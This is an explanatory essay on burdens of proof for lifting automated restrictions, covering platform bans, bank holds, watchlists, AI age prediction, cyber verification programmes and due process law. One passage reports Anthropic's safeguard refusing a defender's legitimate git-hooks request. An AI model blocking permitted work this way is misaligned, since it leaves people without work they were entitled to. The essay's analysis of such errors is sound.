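# Who should bear the burden of proof for lifting an automated restriction

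## What a burden of proof decides

An automated restriction is a suspension, hold, listing or lock that a computer system places on a person, firm or machine, and that stops them from doing something they could otherwise do. Social media companies suspend accounts this way, banks hold payments, and government agencies put travellers on watchlists. The operator of an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself, such as sending emails or changing files) may halt it when a safety check fails. The body whose system places the restriction is the imposer, and whoever it falls on is the restricted party. When someone wants a restriction lifted, often nobody can establish whether it was right in the first place. A burden of proof is the rule for that situation. It determines "which party bears the negative consequences of an unproven fact" (*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*,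 2025). Courts have the most developed rules of this kind, but any body that decides disputes under uncertainty has one, even if it is unwritten.

On 24 September 2026, Meta closed the Facebook and Instagram accounts of Jasmine Ault, who lives in Toronto, without advance notice. She had kept the Facebook profile for two decades. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News, Meta's only explanation was that the Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules", and it did not name the rule. Ault appealed, and within minutes Meta told her that the case was closed and she could not appeal again.

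If neither side says anything more, the accounts stay shut. A user who never appeals eventually gets the same result. AARP reports that Meta allows 180 days to appeal a suspension, after which there is no way to get another review. Meta could have written the opposite rule, under which the same silence would restore the account, and Ault's conduct would be the same under either rule.

### Four parts of the rule

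The phrase "burden of proof" covers two duties that common-law lawyers keep apart. The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence or lose the point. If Meta bears it, Ault wins on what is publicly known, because a bare statement that an account breaks the rules is not evidence. If Ault bears it, she loses, because she would have to produce evidence that she did not break a rule nobody has identified.

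The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decider, so the side carrying it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose Meta produces a log showing that someone posted a forbidden image from Ault's account, and Ault produces a record of a login that night from a device she does not own. The reviewer cannot tell whether Ault or an intruder posted the image. The account is therefore restored if Meta has the burden of persuasion and stays shut if Ault has it. On the model in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020), a party with this burden fails if any step of its argument remains in unresolved conflict, so Meta could be plainly right that the image breaks a rule and still lose over who posted it. Real users have described similar disputes. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation,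 drew more than 750 public comments, some of them from people who said strangers had taken over their accounts and got them banned.

The two duties can fall on different parties, even on a single issue. *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a summary of American evidence law, gives self-defence as an example. In some jurisdictions, the accused must produce some evidence of self-defence, and the prosecution must then persuade the court that the accused did not act in self-defence. An appeal against a ban could work the same way, with Ault producing evidence of the strange login and Meta then having to show that she posted the image herself.

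The standard of proof is separate from the burden. It sets how convincing the evidence must be, from reasonable suspicion to near certainty. Say the reviewer is 70 per cent sure that Ault posted the image. Under the usual standard in American civil courts, more likely than not, the ban stands. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which scholars commonly place between 90 and 99 per cent (Jellema 2025, *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*). Under that standard, the same evidence is too weak to uphold the ban, and she gets the account back.

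Finally, the default outcome is what happens to the restriction if nobody acts before the deadline. Where few people appeal, it decides most cases. It applies without anyone weighing the evidence, so if nobody opens Ault's file, it makes no difference that a reviewer would have restored the account in a minute. A platform could reverse the result in every neglected case by restoring accounts after 30 days without a decision, while keeping its burdens and its standard the same.

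### Four kinds of restriction

Account suspensions resemble the other restrictions in many ways, but they differ in who bears the losses and who has access to the evidence. The last row of the table covers interlocks, which stop a machine or an AI agent when a safety condition fails and prevent it from restarting until set conditions are met. The account row describes Meta's practice. The other rows describe common arrangements, though particular banks, agencies and operators depart from them.

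| Restriction | Who imposes it | Who holds the evidence | Cost of a wrong restriction | Cost of a wrong release | Usual default outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | Platform | Mostly the platform (posts, logs, the automated flag); the user knows who had access to the account | Lost contacts, archives and income | Further threats, fraud or abuse against other users | The suspension becomes permanent |
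| Fraud hold | Bank or payment firm | Split: the bank has the transaction pattern, the customer knows the purpose of the payment | Late rent or wages, a failed purchase | Stolen money that the victim or the bank may never recover | The payment stays on hold, or the bank cancels it |
| Watchlist | Government agency | The agency, often in secret | Missed travel, repeated searches, stigma | In the worst case, an attack | The listing stays |
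| AI agent interlock | Operator of the agent | The operator (logs, sensor readings, test results) | Delay and unfinished work | Damage from the unsafe action, possibly irreversible | The agent stays stopped |

In all four rows, silence usually leaves the restriction in place, and in three the imposer has most of the evidence. The law sometimes makes the imposer share it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform that restricts content or an account to give the user a statement of which facts it relied on and why the content falls under the rule. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) sampled 25 of these statements from the European Commission's public database, each from a different platform. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. The sample is small, a language model coded it (Brandes checked the coding), and platforms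 leave personal data out of the public version, so the notice the user receives may contain more. Still, a person with only such a statement would struggle to answer it.

Wrongly lifting a restriction often harms different people than wrongly keeping it. In the case before the Oversight Board, the holder of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review the images promptly, and acted only after she complained to employees she happened to know. Leaving the account up harmed her, but she would have had no part in any appeal between Meta and the account holder. The Board upheld the permanent ban. The users who sent in comments described losing friends, customers and income over bans they thought were mistaken or could not understand.

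### When the evidence is strong enough

Decision theory offers a way to set the standard of proof from these two costs. Let p be the probability, on the evidence available, that the restriction is warranted. Let L be the harm of releasing a party who should be restricted, and H the harm of restricting one who should not. Keeping the restriction does harm only if it was unwarranted, so its expected harm is (1 − p)H. Lifting it does harm only if it was warranted, so the expected harm is pL. Keeping is the better choice when

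pL > (1 − p)H

pL + pH > H

p > H/(H + L).

With H = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 0.1. If 12 of 100 held payments are frauds and the bank cannot tell which, p is 0.12 for each. Releasing all 100 does 12 × 9 = 108 units of harm, while holding them all does 88 × 1 = 88. The bank should hold them, although 88 of the 100 customers did nothing to warrant it. If only 8 were frauds, releasing all 100 would do 72 units of harm and holding them would do 92, so the bank should release them.

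The same formula gives the criminal courts their high standard. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. With H = 10 and L = 1, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Jellema traces this calculation to the legal scholar John Kaplan in the 1960s. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harms. Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that high stakes alone do not justify a demanding standard, because they make mistakes in both directions worse.

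Several critics of Kaplan's formula object that it counts only errors, when correct decisions have value too. Jellema reports that writers who all accept the ten-to-one ratio have reached standards from 55 to 95 per cent, depending on what they assumed about correct outcomes. One of them gives a true conviction the value 1, a true acquittal 0, a false acquittal −1 and a false conviction −10, and arrives at 83 per cent. The formula can account for these values if H and L are read as differences. H is how much worse it is to restrict an innocent party than to leave that party alone (here 0 − (−10) = 10), and L is how much worse it is to release a party who warrants restriction than to restrict them (here 1 − (−1) = 2). The formula then gives 10/12, or 83 per cent.

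Another objection to a threshold of 0.1 is that it can keep a restriction on someone who is probably innocent. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, considers any threshold below one half a problem for a theory of criminal verdicts and builds an account that rules it out. In that account, a judge has only two aims, to give wrongdoers what they deserve and to avoid undeserved punishment. A false conviction fails on both and a false acquittal only on the first, so H always exceeds L. Günther reaches this result by deliberately leaving out the benefit of preventing future harm, which is the main reason for holding a payment or stopping an AI agent. The low threshold seems defensible for those restrictions, but much less so for a permanent ban that comes with an accusation. Many people who wrote to the Oversight Board said that Meta had banned them for posting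 child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it, and a one-in-ten probability is a poor basis for such an accusation.

Kaplow similarly distinguishes decisions that only permit or forbid future conduct, such as licensing, from sanctions that people can foresee and adjust to. In the first kind, as in a doctor's choice of treatment, the decider should weigh the harms and benefits of each outcome by their likelihood. The formula H/(H + L) fits these decisions. In the second kind, the standard of proof also changes what people do beforehand. A lower standard deters more harmful acts but also discourages more innocent ones. Kaplow counts the revocation of a licence as a mixture of the two, and an account ban looks like the same mixture. The formula is therefore a starting point for bans, and H should include the lawful posts that other users never write because they fear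 being banned by mistake.

The inputs also vary. H is smaller for a lock on one function than for a ban on the whole account. The value of p depends on how common real violations are among the parties the system flags, and it may fall as the evidence ages.

### Who has to supply the evidence

The formula takes p as given, and a lack of evidence does not automatically make p one half, which would exceed 0.1 and keep the restriction in place. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, show that the right inference depends on what the parties expected to happen if nobody produced evidence. In their example, both parties to a lawsuit have access to a perfectly reliable piece of evidence, such as an undisputed videotape, and both expect the plaintiff to win if nobody produces it. A defendant whom the tape cleared would show it, so if no tape appears, the court should conclude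 that the defendant was at fault, whether the standard of proof is 1 per cent or 99. If both parties had expected the defendant to win without the tape, the court should have drawn the opposite conclusion from its absence.

The inference to draw from missing evidence therefore depends on who had to produce it. Suppose a bank must produce its transaction records to keep a hold in place, could easily do so, and does not. The most likely explanation is that the records do not support the hold, so p falls, perhaps even below 0.1. If instead the customer must produce an invoice, could easily do so, and does not, p rises. Hay and Spier call the choice of threshold and the choice of who must produce evidence "logically independent", since a low threshold is compatible with making the imposer produce the evidence, and a high one with making the restricted party do it. Kaplow likewise separates the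 strength of evidence required from the burden of production and from the rule for ties, and leaves the last two aside.

Hay and Spier propose to assign the burden of production by cost. In their model the side with the burden presents the evidence only when it helps, and the other side presents nothing, so the plaintiff should have the burden when

(probability that the claim is true) × (plaintiff's cost of showing it) < (probability that it is false) × (defendant's cost of showing that).

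A platform that alleges a violation is in roughly the plaintiff's position. Suppose 90 per cent of its suspensions are warranted, retrieving the relevant log costs it $1, and an innocent user would spend $20 to show innocence. The expected cost is 0.9 × 1 = $0.90 with the burden on the platform and 0.1 × 20 = $2 with the burden on the user. The platform should therefore produce the log, even though p is 0.9 and the threshold may be only 0.1. If proving innocence were cheap enough, or the flag were strong enough evidence of a violation, the burden would shift to the user. In one of Hay and Spier's examples, nine in ten people obey the law and the plaintiff's costs are 1.5 times the defendant's. The plaintiff should then carry the burden unless the initial sign of wrongdoing is more than six times as likely to come from a violator as from someone who complied.

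The model assumes that both sides have access to the evidence, know what it contains and can afford to present it. Under those assumptions, the right side wins whoever bears the burden, and assigning it badly only wastes money. Ault's case doesn't meet them, because she did not know which rule Meta believed she had broken. Her failure to rebut the charge is therefore no evidence that she broke it, and treating such failures as evidence will sometimes lock innocent people out permanently.

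People who agree on the threshold can still disagree about who should supply the evidence and what should happen if no one does. There are five main views. The one most favourable to imposers is that the restricted party should prove the restriction wrong, because that party knows its own conduct best and a mistaken release can hurt others. The opposite view, which *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) defends for data-driven decisions in general, is that the imposer should have to justify the restriction, because it chose the system and should answer for the harm and uncertainty that come with it. A third view is that every restriction should end on a set date unless the imposer renews it on stated grounds, so that it lapses if the imposer does nothing. A fourth is that the burden should shift. The imposer gives some initial evidence, the restricted party must then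 answer it, and the burden returns to the imposer if the answer is good enough to need rebutting. The fifth, which many engineers hold for machines and AI agents that can do serious damage, is that a safety lock should stay on until someone shows that restart is safe, however long that takes.

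## The case for making the restricted party prove the restriction wrong

Platforms, banks and AI companies usually keep a restriction in place until the restricted party shows that it is wrong. This makes most sense when the doubt is about a fact that the restricted party knows and the imposer cannot see. When someone logs in from a new country and changes the password, the platform cannot see whether that person owns the account, but the owner can enter a code from a text message within minutes. A Bank customer whose large payment to a new payee is blocked can send the builder's invoice just as quickly to show that the money is for building work.

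Hay and Spier's rule, which gives the burden of production to the side with the lower expected cost, supports the companies here. Suppose a chatbot company is right about 80 per cent of the accounts it classes as children's. The company would have to spend $30 to establish a user's age without the user's help, while an adult would spend $2 worth of time on a selfie for an age check. If the company bears the burden, it must produce proof for the 80 per cent of accounts that are children's, at an expected cost of 0.8 × 30 = $24 per account. If the user bears it, only the 20 per cent who are adults must produce proof, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 2 = $0.40. Even if adults valued the lost privacy at $50, that cost would rise to 0.2 × 52 = $10.40, so the user should still supply the proof.

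A useful check must also be harder for attackers than for honest users. Someone who runs 1,000 spam accounts needs 1,000 phone numbers to unlock them by text message. If a number costs 50 cents and each account earns 10 cents, the spammer will abandon the accounts, while ordinary users already own the one phone they need. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* rules, which cover organisations that build software on its models, similarly let a person use identity documents to verify only one account or organisation. This also blocks an honest developer who needs to verify both an employer's account and a private one. The builder's invoice is weaker proof, because a customer may unknowingly send an invoice that a fraudster forged.

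Explaining a restriction can help the people it is meant to stop. If a platform tells a spammer that sending 50 messages in ten minutes triggered the suspension, the spammer will send 49 from the next account. Identity checks largely avoid this problem, since the owner of a hijacked account can prove ownership without knowing what made the platform suspicious. But someone accused of breaking a content rule needs to know which rule it was to show they didn't break it.

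Another argument is volume. Meta disables billions of accounts a year, according to Oversight Board member McConnell in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. At ten minutes each, examining one billion accounts in a year would take about 83,000 full-time reviewers. Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues point out in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* that one person with a script can create hundreds of accounts per second, whereas human review is expensive. Platforms may therefore have to sanction such accounts in bulk.

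They make an exception for established accounts run by a person, recommending human review before any permanent ban because the holder has earned it through effort that a script has not made. There are also fewer cases to review once people have to respond. If one in 1,000 of those billion account holders passed a phone check and asked for a review, 83 reviewers could give each of them ten minutes. The number of accounts is therefore a good reason to restrict them before investigating, but a much weaker one for ignoring the people who respond.

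### Identity checks and the Google suspension

On 28 November 2026 the programmer Noah Dunnagan posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. He said that Antigravity, Google's app for coding with AI agents, had required an ID check before he could use its models, and that Google banned him while he was trying to complete it, as Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral*. He had opened the account, a secondary one, a few years earlier. Google told him that a bot had created it or used it alongside multiple other accounts, according to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026).

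Millions of people saw the post, and many developers took it as evidence that a mistake with an AI subscription could also cost them their email and photos. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind publicly promised to fix the problem, and Dunnagan had the account back within a day. On 30 November Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said it was unrelated to his use of AI. Its automated systems check for signs of hijacking or abuse, much as a bank watches for fraudulent access, and in rare cases they produce false positives. Google promised to expand SMS verification significantly so that more users could lift such suspensions themselves.

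The episode supports the companies' argument that the burden on users is small, since a text message is little to ask of someone recovering an account. But it is poor evidence that the existing process worked, because Dunnagan had a viral post and the attention of a Google DeepMind employee. Most people in his position, as Sharma notes, have only the appeal form, so his one-day wait is a poor guide to how long they wait. At Google's size, false positives can also be "rare" and still affect many people. If they hit one user in 100,000 each year, they would lock out 10,000 people for every billion users.

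The value of a text-message check as proof depends on what the user is suspected of. If the suspicion is hijacking, the check only helps if the phone number was on the account before the strange login, because an intruder can supply a new number too. If the suspicion is that the user is a bot, even a new number is some evidence against it, since numbers are expensive in bulk. Google mentioned a bot in its notice to Dunnagan but referred to possible hijacking or other abuse in its public explanation, so outsiders can't easily tell which suspicion the SMS check would have resolved. Someone who has lost the phone may be unable to resolve either.

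Doing nothing eventually causes harm as well. TechSpot reports that an account that stays disabled for a year may become eligible for deletion. Google said that it does not delete data immediately after a ban, but some users on X replied that files and emails had disappeared by the time they regained access.

Ed Andersen, another developer, also complained that weekend. He said Google froze his payments account after he tried to pay for fried chicken with his Android phone, which stopped his advertising income and removed his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators. Andersen argued that Google should block individual services instead of whole accounts. Google says it already does this for people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity, normally warning them first and then disabling only the service concerned. Narrow restrictions are harder to justify when Google suspects a hijacking,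 because an intruder inside the account can reach everything in it.

### Age checks

OpenAI uses a narrower restriction when it suspects that a ChatGPT user is a minor. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, a model uses signals such as account age, active hours, usage patterns and stated age to estimate whether the user is under 18. If the model estimates that the user is probably a minor, the account moves to ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections. Notebookcheck reports that these reduce graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, and material about dieting and beauty standards.

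The account stays active, and under OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. OpenAI removes the protections if the check confirms that the user is an adult. Persona, an outside company, does the check with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona says it deletes the document within seven days and passes on only the date of birth. Once a user has gone through the check, OpenAI stops estimating their age. Otherwise, a later estimate could put the same adult back into the teen version, and they would have to prove their age again.

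Age restriction is the companies' best example. OpenAI tells users that it suspects they are minors, and adults have the evidence to prove otherwise and can keep using the product while they look for it. An easy way to lift the restriction also lowers the threshold for imposing it. Under the decision formula, a company should restrict a user when p > H/(H + L), where p is the probability that the user is a minor, H is the harm of restricting an adult, and L is the harm of treating a minor as an adult. Suppose that permanently restricting an adult and treating a minor as an adult each do 4 units of harm, which puts the threshold at 4/8, or 50 per cent. If every adult can lift the restriction in a few minutes, H might fall to 0.2 and the threshold to 0.2/4.2, or about 5 per cent. A company that offers a good check can therefore justify restricting people on much weaker evidence.

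However, some adults will refuse the check. When the system began to misclassify adults in January 2026, many objected less to the extra step than to handing over more personal details to correct a chatbot's mistake, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* (2026). Others may be unable to take the check, since OpenAI has warned that some users who see the option to verify are not eligible to use it. If a quarter of adults stay restricted for either reason, the average H in the example is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.15, and the threshold rises to about 22 per cent. A company that sets its threshold as if everyone will verify restricts too many adults.

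### Verified access to AI models

AI companies also block requests that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Defenders make many of the same requests, because they test a system by trying to break into it. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Anthropic's system refused the request as a violation of the usage policy. The error message linked to a form for the Cyber Verification Program, through which users can ask Anthropic to adjust the block.

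Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* divides blocked activities into two groups. Activities in the first group, such as developing ransomware or copying out data in bulk, have almost no legitimate use, so an ordinary application to the exception programme cannot unlock them. Those in the second, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive security tools, also have defensive uses, so applicants can seek an exception. They must provide details about themselves, their organisation and their security work, and attest to certain security controls. Individuals can obtain only the Defense access tier. Anthropic also generally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse.

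Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a successful applicant, listed basic penetration testing, simulated attacks and paid searches for software flaws among the activities that Anthropic would no longer block by default. By approving the applicant, Anthropic accepted that this person, working in this role, probably has good reasons for such requests, even though the applicant has not shown that a particular blocked request was harmless. A trusted researcher therefore doesn't have to argue over each request, but a stolen or dishonest account can do more damage, which helps to explain the monitoring.

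The process can be quick. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Anthropic blocked in the morning and approved about three hours later, and calls the block "the right call". AppSec Santa infers from the early approvals that Anthropic looks for public work tied to a specific organisation, such as published write-ups, named vulnerabilities or conference talks. If that is right, established researchers can meet the burden easily, but an honest beginner may be unable to meet it at all.

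OpenAI asks more of individuals. Its programme, Daybreak, requires a paid plan, a stricter login setting and at least one physical security key before an applicant can start the identity check. The key makes a verified account harder to steal but, unlike a selfie, it costs money. If the check fails, the applicant can try again only if the system offers another attempt. Support staff cannot override the result or give details of the checks behind it. These rules are slightly more generous than those of August 2026, when OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals.

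Refusing to explain a failed check makes it harder for impostors to learn how to pass, but it also keeps honest applicants from learning what went wrong. A security researcher describes this problem in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum that uses the programme's earlier name. The researcher reports passing the identity check but still receiving a message that OpenAI could not verify their identity or that the account was ineligible. Support staff said they could do nothing. Anthropic's programme had accepted the same researcher immediately. A single post cannot show that OpenAI was wrong, since the two programmes have different requirements, but the researcher had no way to find out which requirement was the problem.

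In August OpenAI also corrected a fault in its verification process and withdrew access from the affected accounts. It apologised, then told those users to apply again with no guarantee of approval. One of them wrote in the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that they had been using the service until the day before and now got the message about an unverified identity or ineligible account. Some of these users may never have qualified, but the rule made those who did qualify bear the burden of OpenAI's mistake. Hay and Spier's cost argument doesn't support asking users to supply the same evidence twice when the company mishandled the first check.

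### When users have no way to meet the burden

The main objection to this view is that companies often demand proof without giving users any means of providing it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (October 2025) announced a preliminary finding to that effect about Meta. Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or supporting evidence to an appeal, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. If so, a user with a record of an intruder's login could not have attached it. heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems* reports that Commission officials spoke of hundreds of complaints about Meta's platforms, and that one official said people whose Facebook page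 Meta had blocked faced significant difficulties in appealing.

Meta denied breaking the law but later agreed to change the process. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitments legally binding and gave it four months to carry them out, as it announced in *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta will add a text box where users can explain their complaint and let them attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The Commission accepted these commitments instead of ruling that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, so its finding remains preliminary.

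The change could be decisive for a user in the EU whose account was hijacked. It helps someone in Jasmine Ault's position much less, partly because she lives in Canada, but also because a text box and three files are of little use to someone who hasn't been told which rule she is accused of breaking.

The Oversight Board reached a similar view of Meta's process in June 2026, although it upheld the ban it reviewed. Meta had referred the case, and the account holder made no statement. The Board could decide without one because Meta had the decisive evidence, the two posts threatening the journalist. The outcome therefore gives little support for making users prove their innocence. When the question is whether a post broke a rule, the platform can usually produce the post with almost no effort.

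The Board's criticisms concerned what users can learn about a restriction and how they can contest it. Meta said on one page that five strikes (recorded violations) may lead to a 30-day restriction on creating content, but on another page it said ten. The Board wants platforms to name the rule a user broke, keep the reasons available after a ban and accept written arguments on appeal. It also considers an appeal ineffective if the company reruns the same automated process on the same inputs. It thinks human review matters most where a single violation can end an account, because one mistake then does so much harm. These principles are meant for the industry and do not bind Meta, since the case was a pilot without formal recommendations.

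Meta gave the Board a reasonable answer. It said that it had restricted the account ten times before the ban, seven times for 30 days, and that it usually tells users which policy they have broken. It also argued that it needs flexibility to act quickly against dangerous accounts. However, the restrictions only stopped the holder from broadcasting live, and the Board doubted that this does much to discourage violations in ordinary posts. McConnell credits Meta with doing more than most social media companies to address the wider complaint about unexplained bans. In 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant that helps users see why their content was removed and how to appeal.

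The companies' remaining defence is that telling users why they were restricted helps attackers. This is a good argument when a platform suspects someone because of their behaviour, as with the spammer's 50 messages, since giving the reason would almost reveal the detection method. The platform can then withhold the reason and offer a phone or identity check instead. But the argument is weak when the accusation is about content. Meta could tell Ault which post broke which rule without revealing how it found the post, and she could then say whether she wrote it, what it meant or who else had her password.

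## The case for making the imposer justify the restriction

Zeeshan Aslam Khan, who delivered food for Uber Eats in Australia, also had to answer an accusation without knowing what it was. In July 2025 a customer complained that he had asked her at 1 a.m. whether she was alone and had family nearby, and wanted her Snapchat details. Uber Eats suspended him the next day. It told him only the date and that a customer had felt uncomfortable about "personal questions". Khan guessed that the complaint came from a man who had seemed drunk, and explained how he had kept his distance, but the complainant was a woman from a different delivery. Uber Eats closed his account on 29 July. In *Zeeshan Aslam Khan v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026), the Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal, ordered the company to reopen it.

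Cases like Khan's are the main reason to put the burden on the imposer. To prove that he had never asked a customer an improper question, Khan would have had to account for every delivery he made that day. Uber Eats only had to present him with one conversation. It already had the customer's message and the trip data, and it could have asked her for more details. It also chose to act on the complaint, and whoever chooses to stop a person from working owes that person a reason. A company can also spread the cost of proof across its deliveries. If Uber Eats spends $50 investigating one complaint per 10,000 deliveries, the cost is half a cent per delivery. A worker who wrongly loses an account may lose their whole income.

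These arguments work best for accusations about conduct, and less well for doubts about age or identity. Some people who accept them want the imposer only to produce its reasons and evidence, while others want it to carry the burden of persuasion as well.

### The three-factor test

In the United States, the argument usually starts from due process, the constitutional rule that the government must follow a fair procedure when it takes away someone's liberty or property. The rule binds public agencies, not companies such as Meta or Uber, but courts applying it have had to decide how much an imposer must do before it acts. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976).

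Eldridge received disability benefits. In 1972 a state agency concluded, from a questionnaire and reports by his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, that he had recovered. It sent him its reasons and invited more evidence, he replied by letter, and the payments stopped. Eldridge argued that the government owed him a hearing first. The Court disagreed after weighing three factors:

- the private interest at stake
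- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and the probable value of further safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

The Court thought a disabled worker was likely to need the money less than someone on welfare, because disability benefits did not depend on financial need. It also thought medical reports were easy to judge on paper, and it expected most people to ask for a hearing if payments continued until the decision. A worker who won would receive back pay, but a decision after a hearing took more than a year. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed to signs that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure in the meantime and that his family had to sleep in one bed.

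For an automated suspension, the test tends to favour cheap safeguards over expensive ones. Suppose a delivery platform suspends 1,000 workers a month, 120 of them wrongly, and each wrongly suspended worker loses $1,200. Telling all 1,000 exactly what they are accused of, and having a person read their replies, costs $15 each, or $15,000. If that catches half of the mistakes, it saves workers 60 × 1,200 = $72,000, so the platform should do it. Full hearings cost $400 each, or $400,000, and would save only another $72,000 even if they caught the other 60 mistakes. The result could shift towards more safeguards if the workers have no savings, since they may lose their homes after a month without pay. It could shift towards fewer if the platform must let everyone keep working until the process ends, because the 880 workers it was right to suspend may do more harm in that time.

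*Mathews* supports a duty to give reasons more clearly than it supports putting the burden of persuasion on the imposer. The Court left Eldridge with the burden of proving that he was still disabled. But before the agency stopped paying, it had to tell him its reasons, summarise its evidence and let his representative see the file. Meta gave Jasmine Ault none of this. *Goss v. Lopez*, which *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) takes as a model of basic fairness, requires something similar even for school suspensions of ten days or less. The school must tell the student the charges and, if the student denies them, explain the evidence and give the student a chance to respond.

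### When software makes the decision

Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argued that the three-factor test handles automated decisions badly. The test has to compare the high fixed cost of working out a system's logic with benefits that build up over many cases. Suppose an expert review of the delivery platform's software costs $500,000. One worker's loss of $1,200 can't justify that expense. But if a fault in the software causes 100 of the 120 wrongful suspensions each month, the fault costs workers $120,000 a month, and the review pays for itself in just over four months.

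Michigan's automated system for reclaiming benefits, MIDAS, charged more than 40,000 people and billed them about five times their original benefits. According to *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, 93 per cent of the charges were erroneous. Individual hearings are a slow way to find a fault that affects many people, especially because hearing officers, in Citron's account, tend to presume that the computer is right. She proposed that quality control of the system should partly replace disputes between the agency and each claimant. On this view, the imposer must show both that its software is reliable and that the person committed a violation, because a flag is good evidence of a violation only if the system's flags are usually right.

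Later writers differ over what else automation requires. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* argues that people must have a human decision-maker, a chance to explain their case, an explanation of the judgment and an appeal, and that they should not be able to sign these rights away. In its hypothetical example, a state offers disabled claimants an extra $20 a month if they let a machine-learning program end their benefits with no appeal. The paper argues that courts should reject such bargains.

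Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, argues in Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026) that an agency using a "black box" model cannot give meaningful notice, because the person affected cannot learn which factors affected the decision. He recommends interpretable models, which show their factors and weights, and says they perform just as well. One of his examples is Francisco Arteaga, whom police arrested for robbery after a facial recognition match. Arteaga spent nearly four years in pretrial detention while he fought for information about the system.

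Garrett's proposal helps most when a score is the reason for a decision, as it may be with health benefits. When the accusation is about a post or a delivery, explaining why software raised a flag cannot replace evidence of what happened. Uber Eats, for example, could have presented the complaint to Khan for a response without explaining any software.

### What the law makes imposers do

Lenders may turn people away because of an entry in a credit report, although the entry itself prohibits nothing. American law makes the credit bureau that keeps the report bear the risk of missing evidence. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, the bureau must investigate a disputed entry free of charge within 30 days. It may take up to 15 more if the consumer sends relevant information during that time. The bureau must delete or modify any entry that it finds inaccurate or incomplete,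 or that it cannot verify. It can restore a deleted entry only if the company that supplied the information certifies that the information is complete and accurate.

Under a similar rule, Meta would have had 30 days from Ault's appeal to confirm that she had broken one of its rules, and would otherwise have had to restore her account. Under the credit rule, consumers still have to dispute the entry first, and the bureau can drop the dispute as frivolous if they don't supply enough information to investigate. It must then tell them why, and what it needs, within five business days. The statute requires a "reasonable" investigation but sets no standard of proof for verification, so a bureau that only asks a lender to confirm its own records may learn very little.

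The American rule on computer matching applies before any harm occurs. Federal agencies have compared databases since at least the 1970s to find people who receive benefits improperly. According to Ortiz's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (2022), a 1988 law requires agencies to verify a match independently before they cut or stop a payment. They must also notify the recipient and allow 30 days to contest the finding, unless the programme has its own deadline. The law's text on FindLaw gives ten days for certain veterans' education benefits. A House committee wrote in 1990 that no one should lose a benefit simply because their name came up as a "raw hit".

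Unlike the credit rule, this protects people who would never file a complaint. But the law has wide exceptions. Since 1990, an agency's internal Data Integrity Board has been able to waive verification when the information covers only a person's identity and the benefits paid, and the board is highly confident in its accuracy. Congress also exempted many matches for tax and law enforcement, and the law does not cover matches with private companies' data.

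European data protection law mainly regulates who makes a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 22 sets no standard of proof, and it does not lift a restriction when the company fails to justify it. A platform could therefore give Khan a human reviewer and still expect him to disprove the complaint.

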